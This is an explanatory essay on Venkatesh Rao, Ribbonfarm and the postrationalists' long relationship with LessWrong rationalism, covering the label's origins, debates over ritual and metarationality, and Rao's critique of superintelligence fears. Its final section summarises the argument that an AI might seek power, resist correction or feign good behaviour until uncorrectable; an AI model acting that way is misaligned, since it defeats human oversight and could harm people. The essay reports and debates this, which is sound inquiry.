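# Venkatesh Rao, Ribbonfarm and the postrationalists: their relationship with LessWrong rationalism

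## Who is Venkatesh Rao, and how did Ribbonfarm come to be called postrationalist?

Venkatesh Rao is a writer and consultant who ran the blog Ribbonfarm from 2007 to 2024 and now publishes a newsletter called Contraptions. Readers often count him among the postrationalists, a loose set of bloggers and social media users who abandoned the rationalist community's outlook or were close to it, and who want to keep its tools but don't think they are enough. The rationalist community grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays and the forum LessWrong, and shares little more than a name with the philosophical doctrine called rationalism. Rao did not come from the community, but he and its members have shared friends and readers online for almost twenty years. In 2026 he began openly criticising the community's influence over artificial intelligence.

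### Rao and his blog

In *2023 Ribbonfarm Extended Universe Roundup*, Rao (2023) introduces himself as a former engineer and researcher who gave up a regular salary in 2011 and has since worked as an independent consultant, mostly in the technology sector. He started the blog before he became a consultant. The better-known posts in his guide *For New Readers* include "The Gervais Principle", which reads the television comedy *The Office* as a theory of how companies work, and "A Big Little Idea Called Legibility", about how states tend to simplify complicated things, such as wild forests, until officials can measure and tax them. The blog had 1,061 posts and almost two million words by February 2022, and 1,133 posts when it closed.

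Ribbonfarm's archive page lists guest essays from 2012 onwards and describes Sarah Perry as a regular co-writer for several years. Perry wrote about ritual, sacredness and why apparently irrational customs might be useful. She is at least as important as Rao in the history of the "postrationalist" label.

In October 2024, Rao announced in *Ribbonfarm is Retiring* (2024) that he would publish nothing new on the blog after 13 November, his fiftieth birthday. He had been writing on Substack since 2019, by his account in *Mappy New Year*, and that November he renamed his newsletter there, which had been called Ribbonfarm Studio. In *Ribbonfarm Studio Contraptions*, he said he changed the name because the blog was retiring. The old site survives as an archive, curated by vgr_zirp, a chatbot Rao built on the text of the blog, his books of the period and his Twitter history. In *Ribbonfarm Resurrected*,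 he calls it a digital ghost of himself.

### The rationalist community

The rationalists started at about the same time. Asterisk's *Rat Traps* traces their style of writing to the comments section of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgement. Yudkowsky was a prominent contributor to the blog, which later became the economist Robin Hanson's own. Yudkowsky's essays on how to think more clearly, about six hundred by his own count, became known as the Sequences. In 2009 he founded LessWrong as a forum for people who wanted to practise what he described.

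The journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus (2020) described the rationalists' premise as the idea that people can overcome their natural biases with training and effort. He found many rationalists in or around Silicon Valley, working as programmers, mathematicians and computer scientists, with a shared interest in artificial intelligence and effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. EA's membership overlaps heavily with the rationalists'. The EA Forum's *Rationality community* page also lists existential risk and Bayesian epistemology among their interests. Bayesian epistemology treats beliefs as probabilities that a person should revise as evidence comes in.

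Rationalists also met in person, mainly in Berkeley, California. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the filing of papers for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs training workshops, to July 2011. By 2014 the official LessWrong meetup in Berkeley mattered less than a larger crowd of people from LessWrong, CFAR and Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI, who all knew one another and went to the same parties. Scott Alexander was probably the most widely read rationalist writer online by then. Lewis-Kraus calls his blog, Slate Star Codex, perhaps the community's premier public venue.

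### Two maps

In February 2012 Rao published *The Greater Ribbonfarm Cultural Region*, a map of an imaginary landscape that he later kept on the blog's "You Are Here" page. He had made a first version nearly a year earlier, after a long road trip across the country on which he met readers and got a sense of what else they read. Less Wrong (then written as two words) came up often, as did Hacker News, the comic strip xkcd and several sites about the collapse of civilisation. He said that he could not describe what Ribbonfarm was about but could place it fairly well among its neighbours. When a reader asked why the map had no "Talebistan", after the writer Nassim Taleb, Rao replied that it obviously lay past the "Less Wrong prairies". So the two circles were aware of each other at least two and a half years before anyone drew Ribbonfarm as postrationalist territory.

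Alexander's map appeared on 5 September 2014 under the title *Mapmaker, Mapmaker, Make Me A Map*. He wanted a chart of the rationalist community like the ones others had made of the internet, and he drew it as a fantasy continent, with blogs as cities sized roughly by traffic. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, remembers Alexander putting Ribbonfarm in a corner of the map with the tag "postrationalist". That is nearly right, but the label applied to a whole country, PostRationality, which Ribbonfarm shared with four other blogs: David Chapman's Meaningness, Kevin Simler's Melting Asphalt, A Wizard's Word and Yearly Cider.

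Alexander also put neoreactionaries, social justice bloggers and Christians on the map, so a place on it did not imply membership. One reader remarked that agreement with the rationalist consensus was clearly not required. Readers were also unsure what the PostRationality movement was. One asked outright, and another read the "About" pages of the blogs listed under that name and learned nothing beyond what the name suggested. A third read Yearly Cider and found nothing outside LessWrong orthodoxy. That reader had seen the word only once before, in connection with Will Newsome, a LessWrong user known for being deliberately hard to understand.

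Darcey Riley, who wrote the blog Yearly Cider, answered them a couple of weeks later. In *Postrationality, Table of Contents*, Riley (2014) thought that Newsome or another user, Steve Rayhawk, had invented the term. Riley had then "sort of redefined it", and took the blame for its coming to mean this cluster of blogs. This is the best evidence of where the label came from, because Riley wrote within weeks of the map, belonged to the group in question, and didn't claim to have invented the term. The account also agrees with what Alexander's reader remembered about Newsome.

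By Riley's definition, rationalists and postrationalists share a theory of knowledge, in which concepts belong to our map of the world and should not be mistaken for the world, and both aim to think better and get what they want. They differ in method. Riley described rationalists as distrusting intuition and feeling and preferring explicit calculation, and postrationalists as trying to work with intuition and improve it, for instance through meditation or ritual. Riley also listed some looser traits of postrationalists, including a taste for trying on new worldviews, and gave Ribbonfarm's motto of "refactoring perception" as the example. Riley warned that the definition was personal and that the other four blogs might not accept it.

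Tara Isabella Burton, in *How "post-rationalism" is reshaping tech culture*, describes postrationalists as people who once belonged to the rationalists or a neighbouring group, such as effective altruism, and then grew disillusioned. This fits many postrationalists but not Rao, who had never been part of LessWrong. By his own account, his blog and Overcoming Bias began separately around 2006 and 2007, and people came to define him partly in relation to the rationalists because he was in their intellectual neighbourhood. The neighbourhood on Alexander's map then gained a reputation as the place to go for readers who had "outgrown" rationalism or were curious about what lay outside it.

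Rao helped create part of the cluster himself. Simler had been writing for Ribbonfarm since 2012, and in Melting Asphalt's *2014 Meta* (2014) he thanked Rao for a residency there that he finished that year. Two of the five blogs in Alexander's country were therefore already connected independently of LessWrong. But Alexander's name for the group stuck. Rao says that he has put the rationalists on his maps too, with no particular effect, because his writing lacks Alexander's influence on how other people see the landscape. He did not fight the label. The notes to *Trace of the Weirding*, his 2016 walk through his own map, refer readers to LessWrong, Alexander's map and an introduction to postrationality by Perry.

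### The Berkeley reading circle

A second story about the word comes from people who had themselves been rationalists. Gordon Worley, a LessWrong writer who later took up Zen practice, told it in a talk published as *A Short History of Postrationality*. It starts at a house party in Berkeley in 2014 or 2015, where Worley, Malcolm Ocean and Ethan Ashkii talked late into the night about Robert Kegan, a psychologist who describes adult life as a series of stages in how people make sense of themselves. That conversation led to a book club, which met every two or three weeks.

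Disappointment with CFAR's workshops drove it. Friends of theirs had attended and, as far as Worley could see, were not getting any better at reaching their goals. The circle decided that the missing element was something like practice, since a person could reason out a plan carefully and still be unable to live by it. Their first book was probably *The Inner Game of Tennis*, a 1970s sports manual that Worley considers a book about Zen in disguise. They read *Impro*, by the theatre teacher Keith Johnstone, for its chapters on masks and trance. They worked through two of Kegan's books and then the manual for his "subject-object interview", a method of assessing which stage someone has reached, which they tried on each other. They also read Chapman's *Meaningness* and, on Ribbonfarm, the essays of Rao and Perry.

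Worley believes he introduced the word "postrationalist" and got the group to apply it to themselves. He had been reading Husserl, Heidegger and Sartre, and he modeled the term on the shift from modernism to postmodernism. Elsewhere in the talk he goes further and says he coined "postrationality".

The dates count against the larger claim. Alexander had the word on his map by early September 2014. Worley is openly vague about when the party took place, so it could have been earlier, but the circle formed only after the party, and its members did not think of themselves as postrationalists at first. For Worley to be the source, the party, the book club and the new name would all have to fit into the first eight months of 2014, and Riley would have to be wrong about Newsome and Rayhawk. The reading list also suggests a later date. The earliest of Perry's essays in the archive's selection is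 from 2015, and Rao mentioned in *The Greater Ribbonfarm Cultural Region 2015*, published that September, that she was now a contributing editor. If the circle read her on Ribbonfarm, it probably did so after Alexander drew his map.

Worley's account explains how a group of dissatisfied rationalists chose the label for themselves and found Rao, but it cannot explain how Ribbonfarm got the same label. According to Worley, Ribbonfarm connected them with a larger group of people who had reached similar ideas from outside the rationalist movement. Worley may have come up with the word independently, since he reached it through postmodernism, which is a natural route. When a reader of the talk brought up the 2014 map and quoted Riley's post on who invented the term, Worley conceded that he had forgotten about the post and was not the best person to write an accurate history.

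Chapman prefers the term "metarationality", by which he means judging when and how to apply a formal system of reasoning, such as a statistical model or a company's rulebook. Nothing inside a model can settle whether it suits a particular case, so deciding that takes metarational skill. Many people use "metarationality" and "postrationality" interchangeably, including Worley, who says there are two words only for historical reasons. Still, metarationality is a skill that a committed rationalist might also have, while "postrationalist" describes a kind of person and soon came to describe a social group.

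### Twitter, and Worley's regret

The Berkeley circle broke up when its members felt they had worked out what they came for and moved on. Some of them wrote about it, but by then the conversation had largely shifted to Twitter, where it merged with the one around Ribbonfarm. People there called the scene "this part of Twitter", or TPOT, and much of the postrationalists' later discussion happened in it. Burton treats TPOT as another name for the postrationalists, but it is safer to distinguish the two, because anyone can join TPOT and many people who do have never read the Sequences.

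By the end of 2020 it was hard to say what the participants had in common. When someone complained that a critic had failed to summarise the postrationalist thesis, Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that postrationalists were much too "post" to have one. The anonymous essay *Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021) quotes him and disagrees, but it too describes only a loose association of cliques, who had hundreds of thousands of followers between them and habitually obscured what they thought. Insiders joked about this. *A Postrationalist Syllabus*, by the pseudonymous eigenrobot, first denies that postrationalism has ever existed and then gives a reading list for it.

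In that list, Eigenrobot ranks Perry as the most important postrationalist writer and Chapman as the next most influential, and includes nothing by Rao in the "core canon". A commenter under Worley's talk thought Rao had been far more successful than Chapman at creating a scene. These judgements can both be right, because Rao built and kept open the site where Perry and others published, and people who admired their essays could call Ribbonfarm postrationalist without having taken much of their outlook from Rao.

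Worley now says that he regretted the word almost at once. One reason is the group's growth. In a model he borrows from Chapman, the "geeks" who create a subculture attract a casual crowd, which attracts people who exploit both, and he thinks something like this diluted the postrationalists. He also objects to the prefix. He holds that a person has to become good at rationalist thinking before going beyond it, just as postmodern philosophy depended on modern philosophy. But advice to bring one's understanding into the body sounds much the same to an outsider whether it comes from someone who has mastered explicit reasoning or someone who never cared for it. People who never cared for it could then use "postrationalist" as a respectable name for themselves. He suspects that "metarationality" has the same defect.

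## What did Ribbonfarm and LessWrong share, and what did they disagree about?

Ribbonfarm and LessWrong shared some readers and a few writers. Rao says his readership "overlapped significantly" with the rationalist community from the beginning, and two members of that community, Jacob Falkovich and David Manheim, wrote guest posts for him.

Of the 1,714 people who answered a question about Ribbonfarm in LessWrong's 2016 community survey, 64 said they read the blog regularly and another 123 said they read it sometimes, about 11% altogether. Almost two thirds had never heard of it. By comparison, 1,137 respondents said they read Slate Star Codex regularly. The survey also listed a decoy blog to catch people who claim to read everything. Only two respondents said they read it regularly, so the figure for Ribbonfarm is probably not much inflated.

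Ribbonfarm therefore appealed to only a minority of rationalists. Rao could still be right about his own readers, because a small share of a large community can make up a large share of one blog's audience. But the survey did not sample Ribbonfarm's readers, so the only evidence about them is his own account.

Rao calls his friends in the rationalist community "friends with footnotes", the footnote being a disagreement that both sides mostly leave alone. He likes them and thinks they have at least as much integrity as he does, but he doesn't accept their basic ideas and feels no duty to defend what they think or do. He treats other intellectual opponents the same way, and he generally didn't publish opinions that might have damaged a friendship. His differences with the rationalists therefore stayed "largely unlitigated" for almost twenty years, apart from some friendly teasing. Other people,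 including his co-writer Sarah Perry, made most of the arguments now known as the postrationalist critique. He also counts Perry as a friend with a footnote, though of "a different breed".

### The Gervais Principle

Rao's best-known idea reached the rationalists. He published "The Gervais Principle" in 2009, and Scott Alexander later reviewed the book version. In *Book Review The Gervais Principle*, Alexander introduced Rao as a "postrationalist heresiarch", meaning a leader of heretics.

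The theory divides a company's staff into three types. Rao took their names from a cartoon but uses them in his own sense. Sociopaths are ambitious and would rather succeed than be liked. They need not be evil, and Rao counts Gandhi as one. Losers are ordinary employees who do what their wages require and care more about friends and belonging than about power. The Clueless take the official rules seriously and work harder than the rewards justify. According to the principle, the Sociopaths at the top leave the Losers where they are and promote hard-working Clueless people, who are loyal and never see a betrayal coming, into middle management. They groom certain underperformers as future Sociopaths, because they assume these people have noticed that entry-level work is a bad bargain and are already scheming to escape it.

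Rao then explains the types psychologically, arguing that people get stuck at whatever stage of life rewarded them most. Someone who excelled at school, for example, may go on treating the whole world as a school. Alexander observes that at this point the business book turns into psychoanalysis. He also points out that Rao writes as though the types were separate kinds of people, except in one sentence in the middle of the book, where he admits that everyone has a little of all three. But Alexander takes the theory seriously enough to try it on new material, and compares Rao's portrait of the boss in *The Office* with Hannah Arendt's portrait of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann.

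David Chapman's essay "Geeks, MOPs, and sociopaths in subcultural evolution" also describes sociopaths. In his model, which Gordon Worley borrowed, they exploit both the geeks and the casual fans (the "mops"). The shared word suggests a debt to Rao, although the two models work differently. Rao's Sociopaths run the organisation and depend on the other types to keep it going, while Chapman's arrive late in a subculture that worked well without them.

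Eigenrobot calls Chapman's essay essential reading for anyone who belongs to a subculture. LessWrong users have also discussed it. One wanted to rename the types "creators", "true fans", "fake fans" and "fake creators", because abusive people can turn up in any of the groups. The same user then applied the scheme to the rationalists, casting Yudkowsky as the creator, the postrationalists as fake fans who enjoyed the company without accepting the teaching, and Chapman as the fake creator who came to supply them with a new teaching. Another user objected that Chapman had never really been part of the community and had been working on something separate. Worley used the same model against the postrationalists' own newcomers. Since each side can use the model to blame the newcomers it dislikes, it should probably not carry much weight as history.

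### Ritual, explained and designed

Perry's essays on ritual best show the two circles examining the same subject. In *What Is Ritual?*, Perry (2015) starts with behaviour that looks irrational because people give up time, money or comfort for no visible gain. She proposes that this behaviour helps groups cooperate, and that it needs two ingredients to work.

The first is sacrifice. Biologists argue that a costly signal is more likely to be honest, such as the peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow. Similarly, giving up a great deal for a group shows loyalty better than professing it. But sacrifice can't be the whole explanation. Perry cites a study by Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler, who found that religious communes with more demanding rules about food and sex lasted longer, whereas secular communes did badly however much they demanded. She concludes that a ritual must also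 produce a state of mind in which the group's sacred claims feel beyond question. The study found a correlation, so the most committed communes may have both tolerated stricter rules and lasted longer for other reasons.

Perry finds rituals where most people would not look for them. At an arraignment, a court hearing early in a criminal case, the participants exchange little information, yet the hearing takes up a grand room and the time of a judge and two attorneys. In her view, they are making a sacrifice to justice, which helps everyone accept the prisoner's detention as legitimate. She also treats money as a ritual, since paper and ledger entries have value only because people collectively expect them to. She quotes a "colleague", Will Newsome, when setting out the theory. Darcey Riley had tentatively traced the word "postrationalist" to Newsome, a LessWrong user.

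Nine months later Perry addressed the rationalists directly in *Ritual Epistemology* (2015). She described them as a community concerned above all with having correct beliefs, and said she sympathised with both them and the postrationalists. She saw postrationality as a kind of "hyper-rationality", which meant being willing to doubt even the foundations of the rationalist worldview.

Perry's main example is the law. She retells a fable about a tribe of fish people and a tribe of reptile people who cannot trust each other to judge disputes fairly, so they leave the decisions to anyone born with features of both. This judge is often insane, but the tribes are satisfied as long as the rulings are final and more or less reasonable. Perry thinks American courts do much the same job. The robes, guarded rooms and strict rules of evidence persuade people to accept a decision. A more accurate procedure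 with no ceremony would probably fail, because the losing side would not accept it. The postrationalist critique, as she puts it, is that systems that seem irrational often serve people better than purely rational ones.

She doesn't defend every ritual. She says we should worry when the costs outweigh the benefits, and she suspects that modern medicine and education have reached that point. Her evidence on medicine is that the Old Order Amish use very little of it and live at least as long as other white Americans. This evidence is weak because the Amish also differ from their neighbours in diet, work and much else. She also warns that tearing down even a wasteful system is risky, because nobody can replace a working system from scratch.

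James Babcock, a rationalist, objected in the comments that Perry had misdescribed the community. He wrote that rationalists thought it slightly disreputable to spend time debunking easy targets such as energy healing, and that they had adopted quite a lot of ritual themselves. He was right about the ritual. Some LessWrong members have celebrated the winter solstice since 2011, with readings and songs about how people overcame darkness, cold and hunger. The LessWrong collection *Rational Ritual* argues that careless ritual can reinforce beliefs, but that people who are thoughtful about it need not give it up.

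The organiser of the early New York celebration hoped that it would make remote problems, such as threats to humanity's survival, feel as important as they seemed in theory. The organiser also worried about a song praising the singularity, a hoped-for leap in technology, because singing about an uncertain idea in a group can make it feel more certain than the evidence allows. One proposed safeguard was to review the tradition regularly, so that members could rewrite or drop parts that turned out to be wrong.

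Both sides therefore thought that ritual worked, and for similar reasons. Perry asked what existing rituals were for, while the solstice organisers designed a new one to bring people's feelings into line with conclusions they had already reached. Eigenrobot describes a more general version of this difference. When a practice fails to serve its official purpose, a rationalist commonly wants to fix it, while other people become curious about what purpose it does serve. Eigenrobot's example of such curiosity is Robin Hanson of Overcoming Bias, who belonged to neither camp. So the habit that postrationalists admired was present at the start of the rationalist movement.

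### Rao against Perry

Rao only partly agreed with Perry. In a comment under *What Is Ritual?*, evidently his, he said he had invited her to write for Ribbonfarm partly because she "naturally heads social where I head individualist", and that he was plotting a counterattack. He then argued with another guest writer about whether people need shared rhythms, such as weekends. Rao thought some people find rhythms reassuring while others feel trapped by them, and that technology has always come from the second attitude. The electric bulb, for instance, freed people from the cycle of day and night.

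His objection to *Ritual Epistemology*, posted the day it appeared, was more serious. Perry began with churchgoers speaking in tongues, ended with the rules of evidence, and treated both as ways of working out the truth. Rao replied that speaking in tongues may mean a great deal to the speaker but gives nobody else a reason to believe anything. By contrast, others can check the procedure for establishing that a witness was at the junction and saw a driver run a red light, and in many cases a computer could carry it out. He advised her to drop the word "truth" and write about meaning, since something can be meaningful without being true, and vice versa.

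He said that if he were dying and had to choose between six weeks of aggressive treatment and three weeks of music, friends and meditation, he might well choose the three weeks as the more meaningful way to die. But he would still consider it nonsense to say that the music was keeping him alive.

Perry answered that truth and meaning are both matters of how we refer to things, and that accuracy takes effort, so people seek only as much as a situation requires. Courts need a lot of it, but she thought they often got no closer to justice than divination would, and hid their uncertainty behind more impressive ceremony. On this question Rao was closer to LessWrong than to Perry. He still judged rituals by a standard of truth that they could fail, and a rationalist could make the same choice about dying without rejecting anything in the Sequences.

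### One map or several

Chapman and Worley, rather than Rao, developed the charge that rationalists behave as if one formal model could capture the world, though Rao made a related complaint in 2026 about putting numbers on uncertainty. In *A Short History of Postrationality*, Worley says that the typical rationalist "is secretly a logical positivist", meaning someone who hopes to build an accurate account of the whole world from first principles. A group of philosophers tried to do this in the early twentieth century, but their successors gave up on it. Worley knows that most rationalists reject logical positivism when asked, but he claims that they still act as if it were true. Thinking harder does solve problems that nobody has thought about much, and he believes rationalists generalise too far from those successes.

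Worley admits that this argument sometimes requires him to psychologise people. That makes it hard to test, because if a rationalist denies holding the assumption, Worley can reply that it is hidden. His main evidence is his friends' lack of progress after CFAR's workshops, but that could have many other causes.

*Metarationality*, a blog post, quotes a more precise version of the charge from Viliam, a LessWrong user who was sceptical of metarationality. In Viliam's version, a rationalist keeps one map of the world and expects it to become accurate with enough corrections, while a metarationalist keeps several and uses whichever suits the occasion. One map may not be enough, because people interpret new information through the map they already use, and that map also contains their rules for correcting it. Two people could therefore study the same evidence for years and end up with different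 maps. Even if they would eventually agree given unlimited computing power, a human life might be too short for them to get there.

Bayes' theorem, the rule behind Bayesian epistemology, specifies how to shift confidence among the hypotheses a person is considering. If the right hypothesis isn't among them, the theorem won't supply it.

Alexander and Chapman argued about this in the comments on Chapman's blog, and *Metarationality* reproduces the exchange. Alexander asked his readers to imagine someone telling Archimedes that people can judge by eye where a projectile will land, faster and more accurately than he could calculate it. Alexander thought Archimedes would have been wrong to give up on making physics mathematical and train people's eyes instead. Mathematical physics gradually took over tasks that had depended on judgement, perhaps including flying aeroplanes, and Alexander thought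 a theory of reasoning might do the same, though he did not say that anyone had one yet. Chapman replied that he would love to have a tidy system for thinking but strongly believed there wasn't one, and that looking for it distracted people from finding useful, untidy rules of thumb.

*Metarationality* supports Chapman's side largely with evidence from mathematics, where formal reasoning ought to be strongest. The mathematician Bill Thurston listed logical deduction as only one of the mental abilities mathematicians use, along with language, spatial sense, metaphor and several others. Chapman's earlier work in AI also supports his side. He and Phil Agre wrote Pengi, a program that played an arcade game with very little internal representation of its surroundings, relying on what was in front of it at the time. These examples show that skilled thinking need not look like formal deduction,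 but they don't rule out a formal theory of why the skills work, which is what Alexander hoped for.

### "Whatever works"

Rationalists usually answer that the dispute is about a word. Yudkowsky defined rationality by its results, and his favourite illustration is Newcomb's problem, in which a being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly offers a player two boxes. The first holds a small sum, and the second holds a million dollars only if the being predicted that the player would take only that box. Many philosophers say that the rational choice is to take both, since the million is either already there or not. Yudkowsky says that people who take only the second box end up richer, and that a method which reliably leaves its users poorer does not deserve to be called rational. By that standard, a good rationalist will take up meditation or ritual if it helps people reach their goals,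 which leaves postrationalists nothing to add.

Worley has heard this many times. In *A Short History of Postrationality* he accepts that one can define rationality so broadly, but says the definition doesn't describe what rationalists do. A commenter under the LessWrong post *How can we stop talking past each other when it comes to postrationality?* summarised the postrationalists' answer similarly, as the charge that rationalists only say they would change their methods. The commenter then accused postrationalists of a bolder claim, that they have already found the better method but cannot explain it to anyone who lacks it. The definition can't settle the matter, since both sides accept that people should use what works. It is more useful to ask whether rationalists do change their habits, and the solstice celebrations suggest that at least some do.

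The anonymous 2021 essay *Why I'm Not A Postrat* opposes the postrationalists but still considers "rationality is winning" a mistake. It argues that knowing the truth helps most where mistakes have consequences. In society, holding an unfashionable true belief can be a disadvantage. Competitors also copy any successful method, so none can keep winning indefinitely. The essay calls the slogan perhaps the biggest marketing error in the Sequences, because people who had been promised success left when it didn't arrive, and some of them became postrationalists.

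### Whom was Chapman criticising?

Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who help run LessWrong, replied differently. At an online forum called The Stoa, they said that Chapman had not read LessWrong and that his criticism was not aimed at its kind of rationality. *How can we stop talking past each other when it comes to postrationality?* calls this unfair, because Chapman had a LessWrong account with a respectable score and had written a substantial critique of Bayesianism that looked like a critique of Yudkowsky. A commenter defended Habryka and Pace, estimating that about 95% of Chapman's attacks on rationalism had nothing to do with LessWrong. The commenter added that the Sequences themselves discuss many of the problems Chapman raises about Bayesian reasoning, including that some of the necessary calculations are impossible.

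Chapman has said that by "rationalism" he means a tradition much older and broader than LessWrong. But he has also written that LessWrong's central outlook is more or less rationalist in his sense, although some of its writing is clearly metarational. Habryka and Pace are right that the community is not his main target, but he does not exempt it from his criticism.

Chapman seldom names the people he disagrees with. One LessWrong user asked where, in 2024, anyone could find these believers in early twentieth-century positivism, and another replied that university science departments and engineering firms were full of them. Chapman defines "rationalism" as any belief system that makes exaggerated claims about the power of formal methods. Readers must therefore decide whether a claim is exaggerated before they know whether it counts as rationalism, and they usually disagree about whether it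 is exaggerated.

Sympathetic readers had trouble too. *Metarationality* describes first taking Chapman's site for pop philosophy, and calls the emphasis on Kegan's developmental stages a "PR disaster" because it is obnoxious to tell critics they haven't reached a high enough stage. Viliam similarly objected that the "post" in "postrationalist" seemed to mean little more than "smarter than", and pointed out that Yudkowsky never called the use of Bayes' theorem "post-mathematics".

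*Why I'm Not A Postrat* suggests that some of the vagueness was deliberate. It connects the postrationalists' irony with legibility, an idea Rao had popularised on Ribbonfarm, which holds that states simplify things to control them. People who believe this, and who have seen others twist their plain statements for political ends, have a reason to make themselves hard to read. That may be a sensible way to protect themselves, but it also makes bad arguments harder to criticise.

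It also makes life easier for people who never learned to reason carefully and use the label as cover, as Worley concedes. *How can we stop talking past each other* explains this danger with Kegan's stages. At stage three, people depend on others for approval and authority. At stage four they can reason within a system, and at stage five they can move between systems. It argues that the Sequences are valuable because they give stage-three readers a system to learn, even an imperfect one. Pace, who read them at thirteen, seems to have outgrown his first version of that system without help from postrationalists. Someone who hears only that every system has limits may never learn to use one. The evidence for Kegan's stages is thin, as *Metarationality* admits, but the advice to learn a system first doesn't depend on them, because a beginner has to learn a method well before its limits mean much.

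## Why does Rao think fears of superintelligent AI are confused, and how has LessWrong answered?

Rao left most of his disagreements with the rationalists alone, but he was arguing against their fears about AI years before he criticised the movement itself. The argument that he rejects, as people on LessWrong usually make it, goes roughly like this:

1. Developers may build a system that is much better than people at making plans and carrying them out, in many different areas.
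2. They shape such a system by training it and cannot simply write its goals into it, so it may end up pursuing something they did not intend.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch the system off. The system would therefore have a reason to gain power, whatever its goal was.
4. For the same reason, it might resist correction, or behave well until people could no longer correct it.

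The usual illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that keeps making paperclips until it has used up everything else, including us. "Alignment" means getting a system's goals to match the ones its developers intended. People who accept all four steps conclude that developers must solve alignment before building such a system, because humanity might not recover from the first serious failure.

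### Superhistory

Rao published his alternative, *Superhistory, Not Superintelligence*, in May 2021. He starts from a 2009 Google paper, which found that simple algorithms with a lot of data beat complicated algorithms with less. He reasons that if most of a system's ability comes from its data, we should measure how much experience it has absorbed rather than how clever it is. He proposes thinking of AI as "Artificial Time" that people can attach to their own minds. Training a model takes enormous computing power, but running it afterwards takes far less, so someone with a phone can draw on hundreds or thousands of years of experience.

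His main example is Magnus Carlsen, who took the world chess title from Viswanathan Anand in 2013. Carlsen was 21 years younger than Anand, but he had grown up practising against chess programs. Rao argues that Carlsen was therefore the older player in experience, perhaps 200 years old, and that whoever unseats him will be 2,000. Rao, who was 46, thought a good writing assistant might let him write like someone aged 1,046.

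He then applies the same measure to ordinary lives. In a town with a stable population of 10,000, people live through 1 million years of experience in a century. But they mostly repeat what their parents and neighbours did, so Rao puts the total without repetition at about 230 years, or about two hours of new experience per person per year. More experience is new to the individual than to the town, and Rao allows 20 years of it in a life of 100, or 0.2 years per year. If a computer adds another 100 years' worth annually, the person gains 100.2 years of experience per calendar year.

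Rao's numbers are best read as a metaphor. He admits that he made up the chess and writing figures for effect, and he gives no source for the others. They also don't fit together well. He guesses that the average person adds about five minutes to humanity's stock of experience, and that all of human history amounts to tens of thousands of years. But more than 100 billion people have lived, and at five minutes each they would have added nearly a million years.

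The metaphor explains how a person of ordinary ability can get extraordinary results with a machine, but it doesn't answer the LessWrong argument. Chess programs helped Carlsen, but they can also play and win without him. A system with a thousand years of experience could use it to pursue a goal that nobody intended, and we can't infer that goal from how much experience the system has. So Rao's picture is reassuring only if a person remains in charge.

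### Is there something it is like to be an AI?

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* (2022), Rao rejects the belief that AI poses a special danger because it will have a mind like ours but greater. He calls this belief "not even wrong", meaning too muddled even to be false. He says he shares more ordinary fears, such as an AI system misreading X-rays, a faulty update disabling a fleet of cars, or trading algorithms losing billions, but he regards these as hard engineering problems of a familiar kind.

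Rao thinks words such as "consciousness", "intentionality" and "general intelligence" are usually too vague in popular arguments about AI to support any conclusion. He accepts that they point to something real in people and animals, which he calls SIILTBness. The name is short for "something it is like to be", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked what it is like for a bat to be a bat. An entity has SIILTBness if it has its own point of view and a coherent experience of the world.

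Rao argues that a special fear of AI makes sense only if the AI has SIILTBness and that experience helps it grasp reality better than we do. He complains that people argue about the superhuman part without first showing that the AI has a point of view to enhance. They see that a Go program looks more moves ahead than a person, call this greater intelligence, and extend the trend until they have imagined a superhuman being with intentions, which he calls hyperanthropomorphism. He objects that a printed bus timetable also looks a thousand moves ahead, and nobody is afraid of it.

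Rao grants, for the sake of argument, that a computer could have a subjective point of view. He imagines replacing a salamander's neurons one at a time with silicon circuits that do the same job, and he finds no good reason why the salamander's point of view must disappear during the process or why it must survive.

But Rao denies that a language model could get a sense of self from the internet. A child develops one, he argues, because the child meets a real world that can be divided into "me" and "not me". He calls such experience "worldlike". Situatedness (being in a particular place with a boundary around oneself) and embodiment (having a material body and trying to protect or maintain it) could help robots have it. A model trained on scraped text and pictures has neither property, and Rao says its data is not "about" anything in the way an infant's visual field is about the world. At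 best the model might have something like a dream, with no space, distance or physical objects in it. He concludes that there is nothing it is like to be GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time.

This is hard to reconcile with the superhistory essay, where he described GPT-3 as older than the pyramids because of the experience it had absorbed. He could reply that a model can absorb information about the world without having a point of view on it, but then a lack of worldlike experience would no longer be a reason to expect the model to be incompetent.

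Towards the end he concedes that an AI trained in a robot body, or on data with a similar structure, might acquire a point of view. He allows that even AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, may have a very limited one. If developers then made such a system far more powerful, it might pose a real alignment problem, distinct from ordinary engineering. He thinks this is about as likely as discovering that ghosts exist.

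### The reply from LessWrong

Someone shared the essay on LessWrong, where one user said that Rao did not appear to have an account. Only paying subscribers could comment on Rao's site. The exchange was therefore indirect until a subscriber copied questions from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, to Rao's site.

Byrnes was willing to suppose that a powerful AI would need a robot body, but he wrote that somebody would eventually build one, so the case for worrying would be much the same. He asked Rao which of three things he believed: that nobody would ever make such an AI, that it wouldn't want to crush humanity, or that it wouldn't be able to. Byrnes expected that machines would eventually run something like the mathematician John von Neumann's brain a hundred times faster, and copy themselves at will.

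Another reader gave up on the essay early because it seemed to be about consciousness, which has little to do with the fears people usually describe on LessWrong. A third reader went through it point by point and suggested that "intelligence" in these arguments means problem solving combined with fixation on a goal. The paperclip maximiser needs both, but not an inner life. This reader also answered the bus timetable example by pointing out that a timetable's predictions stay the same after roadworks close the road, while a planner would notice and find another route.

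Byrnes guessed, without much confidence, that Rao thought an agent needs a point of view to act effectively in the world. Rao's answer on his own site suggests that Byrnes was about right. Rao wrote that the hard part of acting in the world is coping with worldlike experience, and that computing power alone can't do this. He thought an agent with a hundred times as much computation as a person would not be a hundred times as capable. He suspected that the benefits of more computation level off and that humans are already near the limit, which might be partly why evolution hasn't produced anything smarter. If an AI did have a full point of view, he thought aligning it would be normal risk management, like dealing with sharks or the virus that causes COVID-19.

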